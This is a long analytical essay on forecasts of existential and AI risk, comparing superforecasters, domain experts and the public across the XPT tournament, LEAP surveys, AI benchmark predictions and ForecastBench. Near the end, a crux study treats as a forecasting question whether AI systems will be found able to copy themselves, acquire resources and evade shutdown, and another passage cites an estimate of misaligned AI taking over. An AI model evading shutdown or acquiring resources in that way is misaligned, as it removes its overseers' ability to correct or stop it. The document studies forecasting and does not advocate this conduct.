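Other participants counted the false alarms and crises that nearly led to nuclear war, and estimated how likely each had been to start one. This method uses more of the history, but people have to decide which incidents to count and how close each came to war. Governments may also have kept some incidents secret.

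In a later study with the Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risk, FRI asked about a smaller disaster, in which nuclear strikes kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' estimate was again several times higher than the superforecasters', at 5% compared with 1%.

The superforecasters' 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2045 is hard to reconcile with the XPT. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Interpolating between their answers for 2030 and 2050 gives about 1.5% for 2045. A disaster that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the probability for the smaller disaster should be higher, but it was lower. Different people took part in the two studies, and some may have changed their minds in between. Another likely reason is that people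 give a probability for "nuclear catastrophe" without adjusting it enough for the number of deaths in the definition. If so, the tournament's separate figures for catastrophe and extinction may be less precise than they look.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Over the tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, almost entirely because the experts lowered their forecasts. But the experts' median was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, which could have come from the news rather than from the participants' arguments. He thinks they largely failed to persuade each other.

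The format was partly responsible, because people argued in writing on an online platform and FRI did not require them to speak to each other. Participants who commented on the announcement described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. One spent about ninety minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Another thought strong team identities might have made people more stubborn.

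Many of the arguments also gave the other side little reason to change their forecasts. Karger describes experts who based their forecasts on Ord's book, and superforecasters who replied that it was just one philosopher's opinion. Discussions went better when someone could point to a specific fact the other person had overlooked. There are more such facts about next year's AI spending than about the chance of extinction by 2100.

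Better discussion might not have produced agreement. In a follow-up, 22 people spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and mostly came to understand each other's arguments, but their views hardly converged.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. They think that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most convinced of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

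The long-run forecasts need not reflect bias either. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only after 2040 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. That belief does not as easily explain why the experts misjudged other people's views. Confirmation bias could explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts just as well as it could explain why the experts didn't.

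Even ideal reasoners might not have converged. Sharing information should bring two people closer together if they disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, but people who start from different assumptions can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose two people learn something that is twice as likely to be true if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A person who began at 6% should move to about 11%, and one who began at 0.5% should move to about 1%. The first would still put the risk more than eleven times as high as the second. By the end of the tournament, most of the disagreement may have come from different starting assumptions.

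### Acting on two conflicting estimates

The disagreement does not show who is wrong, and the true risk may be higher or lower than both medians. Karger warns against assuming that it must lie between them. Taking a midpoint is also harder to justify here than on politics or disease, because neither group has a track record on human extinction. The questions that have already resolved do not settle the matter, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

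Karger recommends trying both groups' figures in any calculation that needs one. If the conclusion is the same with 0.38% as with 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If the conclusion changes, the decision-maker should treat it as uncertain. When the economist Matt Clancy asked whether the benefits of faster scientific progress outweigh the dangers, his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

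Other decisions depend less on the exact probability. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both the experts and the superforecasters gave the largest share to AI.

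## How the tournament's short-run forecasts turned out, and how both groups have moved on AI

Besides extinction, the XPT included questions about prices, test scores and other things that people could check within a few years. By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI.

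### Scores on the first 38 questions

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. FRI measured a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, which is small enough to be due to chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the most accurate group would be more accurate than about 57% of the least accurate group.

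Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. This fits the earlier contests, in which proven forecasters easily beat the public but had little or no advantage over experts.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the recent trend. FRI thinks this was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. For example, if ten questions each ask about an unlikely event and none of the events happens, a formula that always answers 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecaster who gives each event 5% gets 0.0025. If one event happens, the forecaster does better, scoring 0.0925 to the formula's 0.1.

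Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast, over five times the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than the no-change formula, but none that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

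### AI and climate technology

The two groups had similar scores overall but did well on different subjects. The experts were more accurate on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
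| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' average was two and a half times the superforecasters', but even the experts gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved after the tournament, so they aren't separate tests of judgement. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would probably have missed all four.

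On climate technology, both groups expected too much, and the experts were further off:

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The hydrogen cost more than twice what the experts had forecast. For carbon capture, the experts' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The Japanese panels made similar errors, as they also expected many technologies too early. The hydrogen result is a further reason to doubt that specialists are generally too cautious about falling costs.

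The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate on climate technology, which didn't. A group that expected more from every technology would get the same results without knowing more about any of them. The AI experts may still have had better information about AI, but two subjects are too few to tell. Moving every expert forecast towards the superforecasters' would have reduced the error on hydrogen and increased it on AI.

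The climate results may also be weak evidence of how specialists see their own field. FRI had mainly recruited experts on other subjects, so the hydrogen price forecasts probably didn't come from engineers working to lower those prices.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

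### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

By 2025 forecasters had seen how quickly language models could improve, but many still underestimated further progress. Some evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI started in 2025. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, whom FRI surveys about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

In late 2025 LEAP asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

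This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a very small test. As a reader pointed out in a comment, it had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems, which was three too few.

Experts also underestimated a change that could make AI more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2025 that most experts in a study of biological risk had not expected AI systems to cross a capability threshold until 2030. The systems had already crossed it in early 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the study as finding that both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biological tasks. This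 is one of the few direct tests of whether specialists exaggerate a danger in their field, and here they underestimated it. But their mistake was about AI, which biologists don't necessarily understand better than anyone else.

A more recent forecast concerns the time horizons that METR, a research organisation, measures for AI systems. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon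 of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast, and another half-hour by December would exceed the other two.

People who follow AI closely have not underestimated everything. Epoch AI's article scores forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If enthusiasm or alarm makes people overestimate AI progress, these forecasters should have overestimated it by a lot.

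| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
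| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Their forecasts for the tests were mostly close, with one clear underestimate, in computer security. Some forecasters had an advantage on FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to 24% while the survey was open. They underestimated revenue by almost half and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting it to be about three times what it was.

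The revenue result counts against the idea that specialists always overestimate how soon people will adopt a technology. Revenue is only a rough measure of adoption, though, since a few customers can account for much of it. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results did little to show whose longer-run forecasts to believe.

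### How far the two groups have moved

LEAP has asked the same people twice how much AI will matter by 2040. It uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the average forecasts from the summer of 2025 with those from the spring of 2026:

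| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters' views on AI moved about twice as far as the experts' did, which halved the gap between the two groups. They now barely disagree about whether AI will transform society. In 2026 the experts gave AI a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity, and the superforecasters gave it 65.5%.

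Most participants changed their forecasts less than the averages might suggest. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, so the averages combine moves in both directions.

The superforecasters also now give earlier dates for advanced AI than the experts do, after giving later ones in the XPT. In that tournament, they expected an AI system with a long list of advanced capabilities in 2060, while the experts expected it in 2046. In LEAP's spring survey, the superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The definitions and the participants were different, so the change from 2060 to 2047 doesn't measure how much anyone's forecast changed.

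The same is true of METR's measure, where the median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. As recently as late 2025, when experts and superforecasters disagreed in LEAP, the experts usually expected more progress.

The experts' answers about time horizons are hard to reconcile. A rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December would mean that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but reaching eight hours only in 2030 would mean that each later doubling took more than two years. The superforecasters' dates imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months. The experts may expect progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered each question without checking it against the other.

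In a LEAP survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. Anyone who attributes the experts' forecasts to a fondness for AI would have to explain why superforecasters are more hopeful.

Superforecasters have become at least as worried as experts about smaller AI disasters. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

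In the same survey, using the XPT's definition of catastrophe, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Both figures are below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without assuming any particular rate of progress. The comparison is rough because LEAP's panel is larger and includes economists, and its question was about catastrophes that AI causes directly. Still, it adds to the suspicion that the XPT attracted unusually worried experts.

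### Conditions on the dates and scenarios

LEAP's date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence assumes that it will arrive, so it is not the year by which experts think it is more likely than not. FRI first asked for the chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that it exists, and the experts' median answer was 80%. FRI then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

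Multiplying by 80% gives the overall probability for each year. A person who held all the median views would give artificial general intelligence a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the medians can come from different people, but it shows that removing the condition moves the 50% date back by several years.

The definition is also demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to FRI's summary gives a different definition, under which the system must beat the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Either definition could be met years before the other, since a system might outperform most lawyers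 without beating the best ones, or beat the best humans at most tasks while remaining very poor at one occupation.

These choices make it hard to compare surveys. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, machines had to outperform humans at every task, including physical work. That seems harder than LEAP's version, yet the median date, 2047, was three years earlier than LEAP's. LEAP's experts may be more cautious than that survey's respondents, but they also had to consider cost and whether a panel would agree.

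In another LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in 2030. FRI at first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but the question had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. FRI corrected its wording after readers pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

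Two forecasters could both answer 23% while holding very different views. One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The other is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The second forecaster gives no chance to a world that most panellists would call rapid. An average of such answers therefore can't show how likely experts think rapid progress is.

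The question about artificial general intelligence avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority of a panel will agree. But the panel's judgment could lag behind the technology if members keep raising their standards.

### Economists and AI specialists

AI specialists may understand the technology well without knowing what it will do to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared them with economists. Their final expert sample had 69 economists and 52 AI specialists, of whom about half worked at AI companies and half in AI policy. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

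Participants forecast the annual growth of US output, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. The scenario specifies what AI can do but not how widely people use it. The table gives median forecasts of average annual growth over the five years up to each date.

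| Group | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups expected economic growth in 2030 to be close to its recent rate. They differed most on growth in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, with the AI specialists expecting 5.3% a year and the economists 3.5%. The superforecasters were closer to the economists. An economy doubles in about 13 years at 5.3% and about 20 years at 3.5%.

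Everyone was imagining the same AI systems, so the AI specialists' higher figure can't come from knowing that the technology will arrive sooner. It comes from a different view of how the economy would respond, a subject on which economists have more relevant training. This is a better reason to discount AI specialists than their forecasts of test scores, which were, if anything, too low. The economists relied on past growth rates, the slow spread of earlier technologies and likely bottlenecks in infrastructure. But those precedents could mislead them if AI systems can do research, because in some economic models growth would then keep accelerating.

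Disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups. Among AI specialists, the middle half of estimates of the chance of slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%. Karger and colleagues estimated that most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views about what highly capable AI would do, rather than from different expectations of AI's capabilities.

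These groups may not be typical of their professions. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, or 2.5%, perhaps because the survey took eight hours on average. They adjusted the economists' results because younger and European economists were more likely to answer, but did not adjust the other groups' results.

LEAP's experts gave similar figures in the summer of 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth. The median expert also expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 after rapid progress, compared with 85 after slow progress. These would be large changes, but 5% growth is far below the explosive growth that some people in the AI industry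 describe.

### Superforecasters on AI forecasting

On one question, superforecasters were the ones predicting AI's impact on their own field. FRI runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. LEAP asked when AI would beat them. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, with a median of 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

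Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of them didn't think losing to AI on the benchmark would mean much. They pointed out that FRI had to adjust the scores statistically, because the humans and the AI systems answered different questions. Many questions concerned weather, sport or finance, where access to data is a big advantage. And with several AI systems entering every two weeks, one might eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in these objections, but they are reasonable.

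AI may catch up with superforecasters even before 2028. In the spring of 2026 superforecasters still had a clear lead on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts their Brier score at about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system. By July Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In overall accuracy, that system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with a win for AI.

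Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating improve accuracy. The company also suspects AI systems of copying. When GPT-4.5 was given prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. FRI planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026, which would at least remove the need to compare new systems with old human forecasts.

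Live contests on Metaculus already avoid that problem. In July 2026, forecasters there gave a 15% chance that an AI system would win the summer's Metaculus Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won on 5 September and that others came second and fifth. Events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so this is only slight evidence that the forecasters underestimated AI.

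*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and the new lead is small enough to be luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, so the best humans may have kept a small advantage.

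Predictions from outside the survey varied much more. *How well can large language models predict the future* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) contrasted two of them. Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1 or 2, which was much closer. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and doubted that they were the right tool. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he thought they were close, though by then he was working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

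The superforecasters' date for their own field, forecasting, looks better than the AI experts' date, and the AI experts' forecasts of AI tests were better than the superforecasters'. Both cases favour listening to people who know the activity. But in both cases AI improved faster than most people expected, so anyone who generally expected rapid progress would have done well without special knowledge of either subject.

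AI systems may still be weaker at predicting what would follow from a decision or event, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander reports that FRI found them significantly worse at such conditional forecasts about a year before he spoke to experts in 2026. Those experts thought AI systems were improving gradually but had not yet caught up with the best superforecasters.

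## Whether accuracy on short-run questions vouches for long-run probabilities

Superforecasters earned their title on questions that mostly closed within a year. Anyone who adjusts a specialist's estimate of extinction risk towards the superforecasters' estimate assumes that the same skill works on events decades away. The XPT is the most direct test of this assumption, because the same people forecast both short-run and long-run events. If those with the best short-run scores had mostly given low risks for 2100, that would be some reason to prefer low estimates.

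According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, accuracy on the first 38 resolved questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The result gives no reason to raise or lower the estimates, since neither the more worried nor the less worried participants were more accurate.

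### What 38 questions can detect

A near-zero correlation between scores and risk estimates probably rules out a strong link, but a modest one could have gone undetected. With 169 people, luck alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. With only 38 questions, scores also depend a lot on luck. If luck caused half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would shrink to about 0.14.

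The 38 questions also provide less information than 38 independent questions would, because some of them, such as the four on AI tests, depended on the same thing. The mix of subjects could also hide a link between short-run accuracy and long-run probabilities, since expecting rapid change made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. If the people who expected rapid change also feared AI most, their gains and losses in accuracy would partly cancel.

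The participants were also similar in skill, and a tournament full of good forecasters can't show much about how the beliefs of good and bad forecasters differ. In the same way, a study of professional basketball players might find little connection between height and points scored, although height clearly helps.

### Why rare events settle so little

It would be better to score the risk forecasts themselves, but this hardly works for rare events. In the XPT, the AI experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. If no catastrophe happens by then, we will still have little evidence about which group was right, because both medians gave that outcome a chance of more than 99%.

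Only a catastrophe could quickly settle which group is right. The experts gave a 99.65% probability that none would happen, and the superforecasters gave 99.99%. If none happens, the evidence favours the superforecasters by 0.9999 to 0.9965, a ratio of about 1.003. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters a 50.09% chance of being right. If a catastrophe did happen, the ratio would be 35 to 1 in the experts' favour, and the same person would give the experts a 97% chance.

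Unless a catastrophe happens, settling the disagreement would take forecasts of many separate risks. If the two groups gave these same probabilities for 880 independent events and none happened, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by about 20 to 1, because the experts' probabilities imply that about three should have happened. But there is no known set of 880 independent ways AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and a forecaster's errors about one such risk would probably affect their forecasts of the others.

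Less extreme questions help a little more. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, someone who started out trusting both groups equally should be 90% confident in the experts, but if he doesn't, they should be only 52% confident in the superforecasters. Some other questions due in 2030 won't separate the groups at all, such as the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, which both groups expected to be about two.

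### Habits that might carry over

The case for trusting the record is that good forecasting habits should help on almost any subject. These habits include starting from base rates, changing one's mind when the evidence changes and not defending one's own side's opinion. Superforecasters did well on questions about many countries and institutions, and in the XPT they roughly matched experts on the experts' own subjects. An AI catastrophe would also depend partly on how governments and armies respond, which is closer to the questions superforecasters know than neural network design is.

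These habits probably don't all carry over equally well to long-run questions. Updating helps on a question that closes in three months because news keeps arriving as the deadline approaches, but it can't do the same for a forecast about 2100 made in 2022. Base rates are useful when people can agree on which past events to count, and for AI they can't. Independence from one's own group seems more likely to help over any time span, though superforecasters are also a group with shared opinions.

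There is little evidence from long-run questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most research on human forecasting covers geopolitical events no more than two years away. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants on Good Judgment's open site, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Even people with good records can doubt that their skill extends to longer periods. One AI-risk sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project said he agreed with Tetlock's original view that long-term forecasts of this kind are very unreliable.

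### What the selection of superforecasters rewarded

Many tournament questions ask whether something will change before a deadline, and usually it doesn't. Over a few months, governments tend to survive and borders rarely move. Someone who generally expects little change can do well on such questions without knowing much about their subjects. In the XPT, a formula that assumed no change beat individual participants. If a tournament picks out people with this outlook, they may underestimate changes that are unlikely in any one year but likely over a century.

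Short-run questions also can't distinguish between small annual probabilities that imply very different long-run risks. Suppose one forecaster thinks a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and another thinks 0.5%. If a year passes without the disaster, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.000025, which are too close for any tournament to tell the forecasters apart. But over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a constant 0.1% a year adds up to a 7.5% chance, and 0.5% a year to 32%.

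Selection could have produced a bias this way, but that doesn't mean it did. The other volunteers in the tournaments could also have learned to expect little change, so superforecasters must have done something more to beat them. Superforecasters have also been willing to revise their views on AI. They underestimated its progress more than the experts did, but between 2025 and 2026 they raised their estimates of its importance twice as much as the experts did.

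Proven forecasters don't all give low estimates either. In September 2022, Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe happened before such AI existed. People can survive a takeover, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

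Several of the participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project who were worried about AI also had strong public records on short-run questions. A good record is therefore compatible with a high estimate of AI risk, but we can't infer from these participants what most good forecasters think, since those who already worry about AI are probably more willing to spend their time on it.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

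The XPT's reciprocal scoring rewarded skill at predicting other participants' forecasts, called intersubjective accuracy. If people who understand a question well can also predict how others will answer it, the people who best predict others' forecasts may also make the best forecasts themselves.

In the XPT, the participants with the highest intersubjective accuracy gave lower risks. The AI experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, but it was 3% among the top fifth of them on this measure. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI was 0.38% for the whole group and about 0.09% for the top fifth.

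People can score well at predicting others' forecasts by holding common opinions. Suppose the median forecast is 1%, and everyone assumes that others think roughly as they do. Someone who puts the risk at 1% predicts a median of 1% and gets an excellent score, while someone who puts it at 20% predicts perhaps 15% and gets a poor one. Neither score depends on the true risk, and in a tournament where most people were worried, the second person would do better.

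Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other people's forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so their advantage may come from familiarity with each other's views.

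There is some evidence that people with high intersubjective accuracy also do well on short-run questions. This doesn't imply that people who do well on short-run questions give lower risk estimates. Even if intersubjective accuracy had a correlation of 0.4 with short-run accuracy and −0.4 with risk estimates, short-run accuracy and risk estimates could be unrelated. They appear to be unrelated in the XPT's data so far.

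### Forecasts over 25 years

In Tetlock and his colleagues' study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat the other participants on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on border changes. This may be because a nuclear weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, while borders often change after a sudden political collapse. AI risk has features of both, since researchers can track the technology but its consequences may depend on political events that no specialist would foresee.

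According to Rosenberg and colleagues' summary of the study, experts beat a simple extrapolation of base rates over 25 years on at least some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than they were over two years or less. So forecasts for the distant future can contain information. But because the study's generalists had no proven short-run records, it can't show whether the best forecasters over one year would also have been the best over 25. The study's two subjects also had many precedents by 1988, unlike human extinction.

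### Twenty-two people look for a test

If nobody can score the long-run forecasts, the next best option is to find an early event that both sides agree would bear on them. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a 22-person follow-up to the XPT to look for such events. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who in the XPT had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The other eleven were worried about AI, and the researchers found them partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the participants' estimates don't represent superforecasters or experts in general.

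The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. They argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

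The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments by the end.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events that would change people's forecasts if they happened or failed to happen, mostly by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants gave the probability of the event and their new estimate of existential risk if it happened. The table gives the medians for five of them. The groups' initial estimates of existential risk were 25% and 0.1%.

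| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
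| XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

The most informative event for each group was a change of mind among people it already trusted. The worried group would lower its estimate by about three quarters if the safety researchers became less worried, but the sceptics wouldn't change theirs. The two sides don't agree on whose judgement counts as evidence, which makes it harder for forecasting records to settle the argument.

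Some popular topics hardly mattered. For the median person in each group, neither faster US economic growth by 2030 nor a law requiring tests of AI systems before release would change the risk.

### How much of the gap an early answer could close

The most promising crux was the first in the table, whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the effect on two participants, a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael:

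| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the evaluators find these abilities, the gap grows, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. If they don't, the gap shrinks. Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into a single figure of 22.2%. The expected gap after the answer is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied a percentage from a logarithmic scale.)

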